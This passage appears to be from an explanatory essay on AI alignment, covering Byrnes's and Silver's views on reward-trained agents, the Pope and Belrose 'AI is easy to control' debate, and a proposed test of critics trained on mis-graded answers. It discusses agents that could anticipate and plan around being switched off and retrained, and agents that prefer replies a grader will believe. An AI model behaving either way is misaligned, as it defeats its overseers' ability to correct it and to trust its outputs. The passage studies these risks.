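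Developers normally deal with bad behaviour by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to keep working until agents can anticipate it and plan around it. Silver has said that a system responding to people's distress would adapt before it did too much damage. He has also said that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that much research remains. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, though he doesn't have one either.

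The first objection seems strong against the plan as written, because the plan doesn't explain how the reward function would recognize feedback given under pressure. The claim that every combination of signals is dangerous is harder to assess, since it rests on thought experiments about agents far more capable than any that researchers have tested this way.

### Could good values be simple to learn?

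Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are more optimistic. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they argue that human values can't be very complicated because almost everyone in a society understands them, so an AI is likely to learn them before it becomes dangerous. Others add that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Developers can often build a working reward model by adding a small output layer to a large language model, which suggests that the language model has already learned most of what the reward model needs.

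In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes replies that most of the essay's case would fail if developers trained future AI very differently from today's language models. Defenders of the optimistic view deny that it depends on language models. They say it's enough that developers can adjust a network's internals directly during training, which nobody can do with a person's brain.

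Another objection is that a simple reward function doesn't guarantee the right values. AlphaZero's reward for chess is just the result of the game, yet its value function is very detailed. Reversing the sign of the reward would have produced completely different preferences. So even if some simple reward function leads to good values, developers still have to find it.

The success of small reward models is evidence that networks can learn to recognize what people approve of. It doesn't show that an agent will pursue those things or prefer them to something equally simple, such as replies that a grader will believe. Gemma, for example, could rank harmful requests above or below harmless ones, depending on the character it was playing.

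Researchers could test the disagreement more directly by training critics on top of a pretrained language model and deliberately grading a known share of the answers wrongly. They could then check on new questions whether each critic favours true answers or the answers a mistaken grader would reward. If pretraining makes good values easy to learn, the critics should still favour true answers even when grading mistakes are fairly common.
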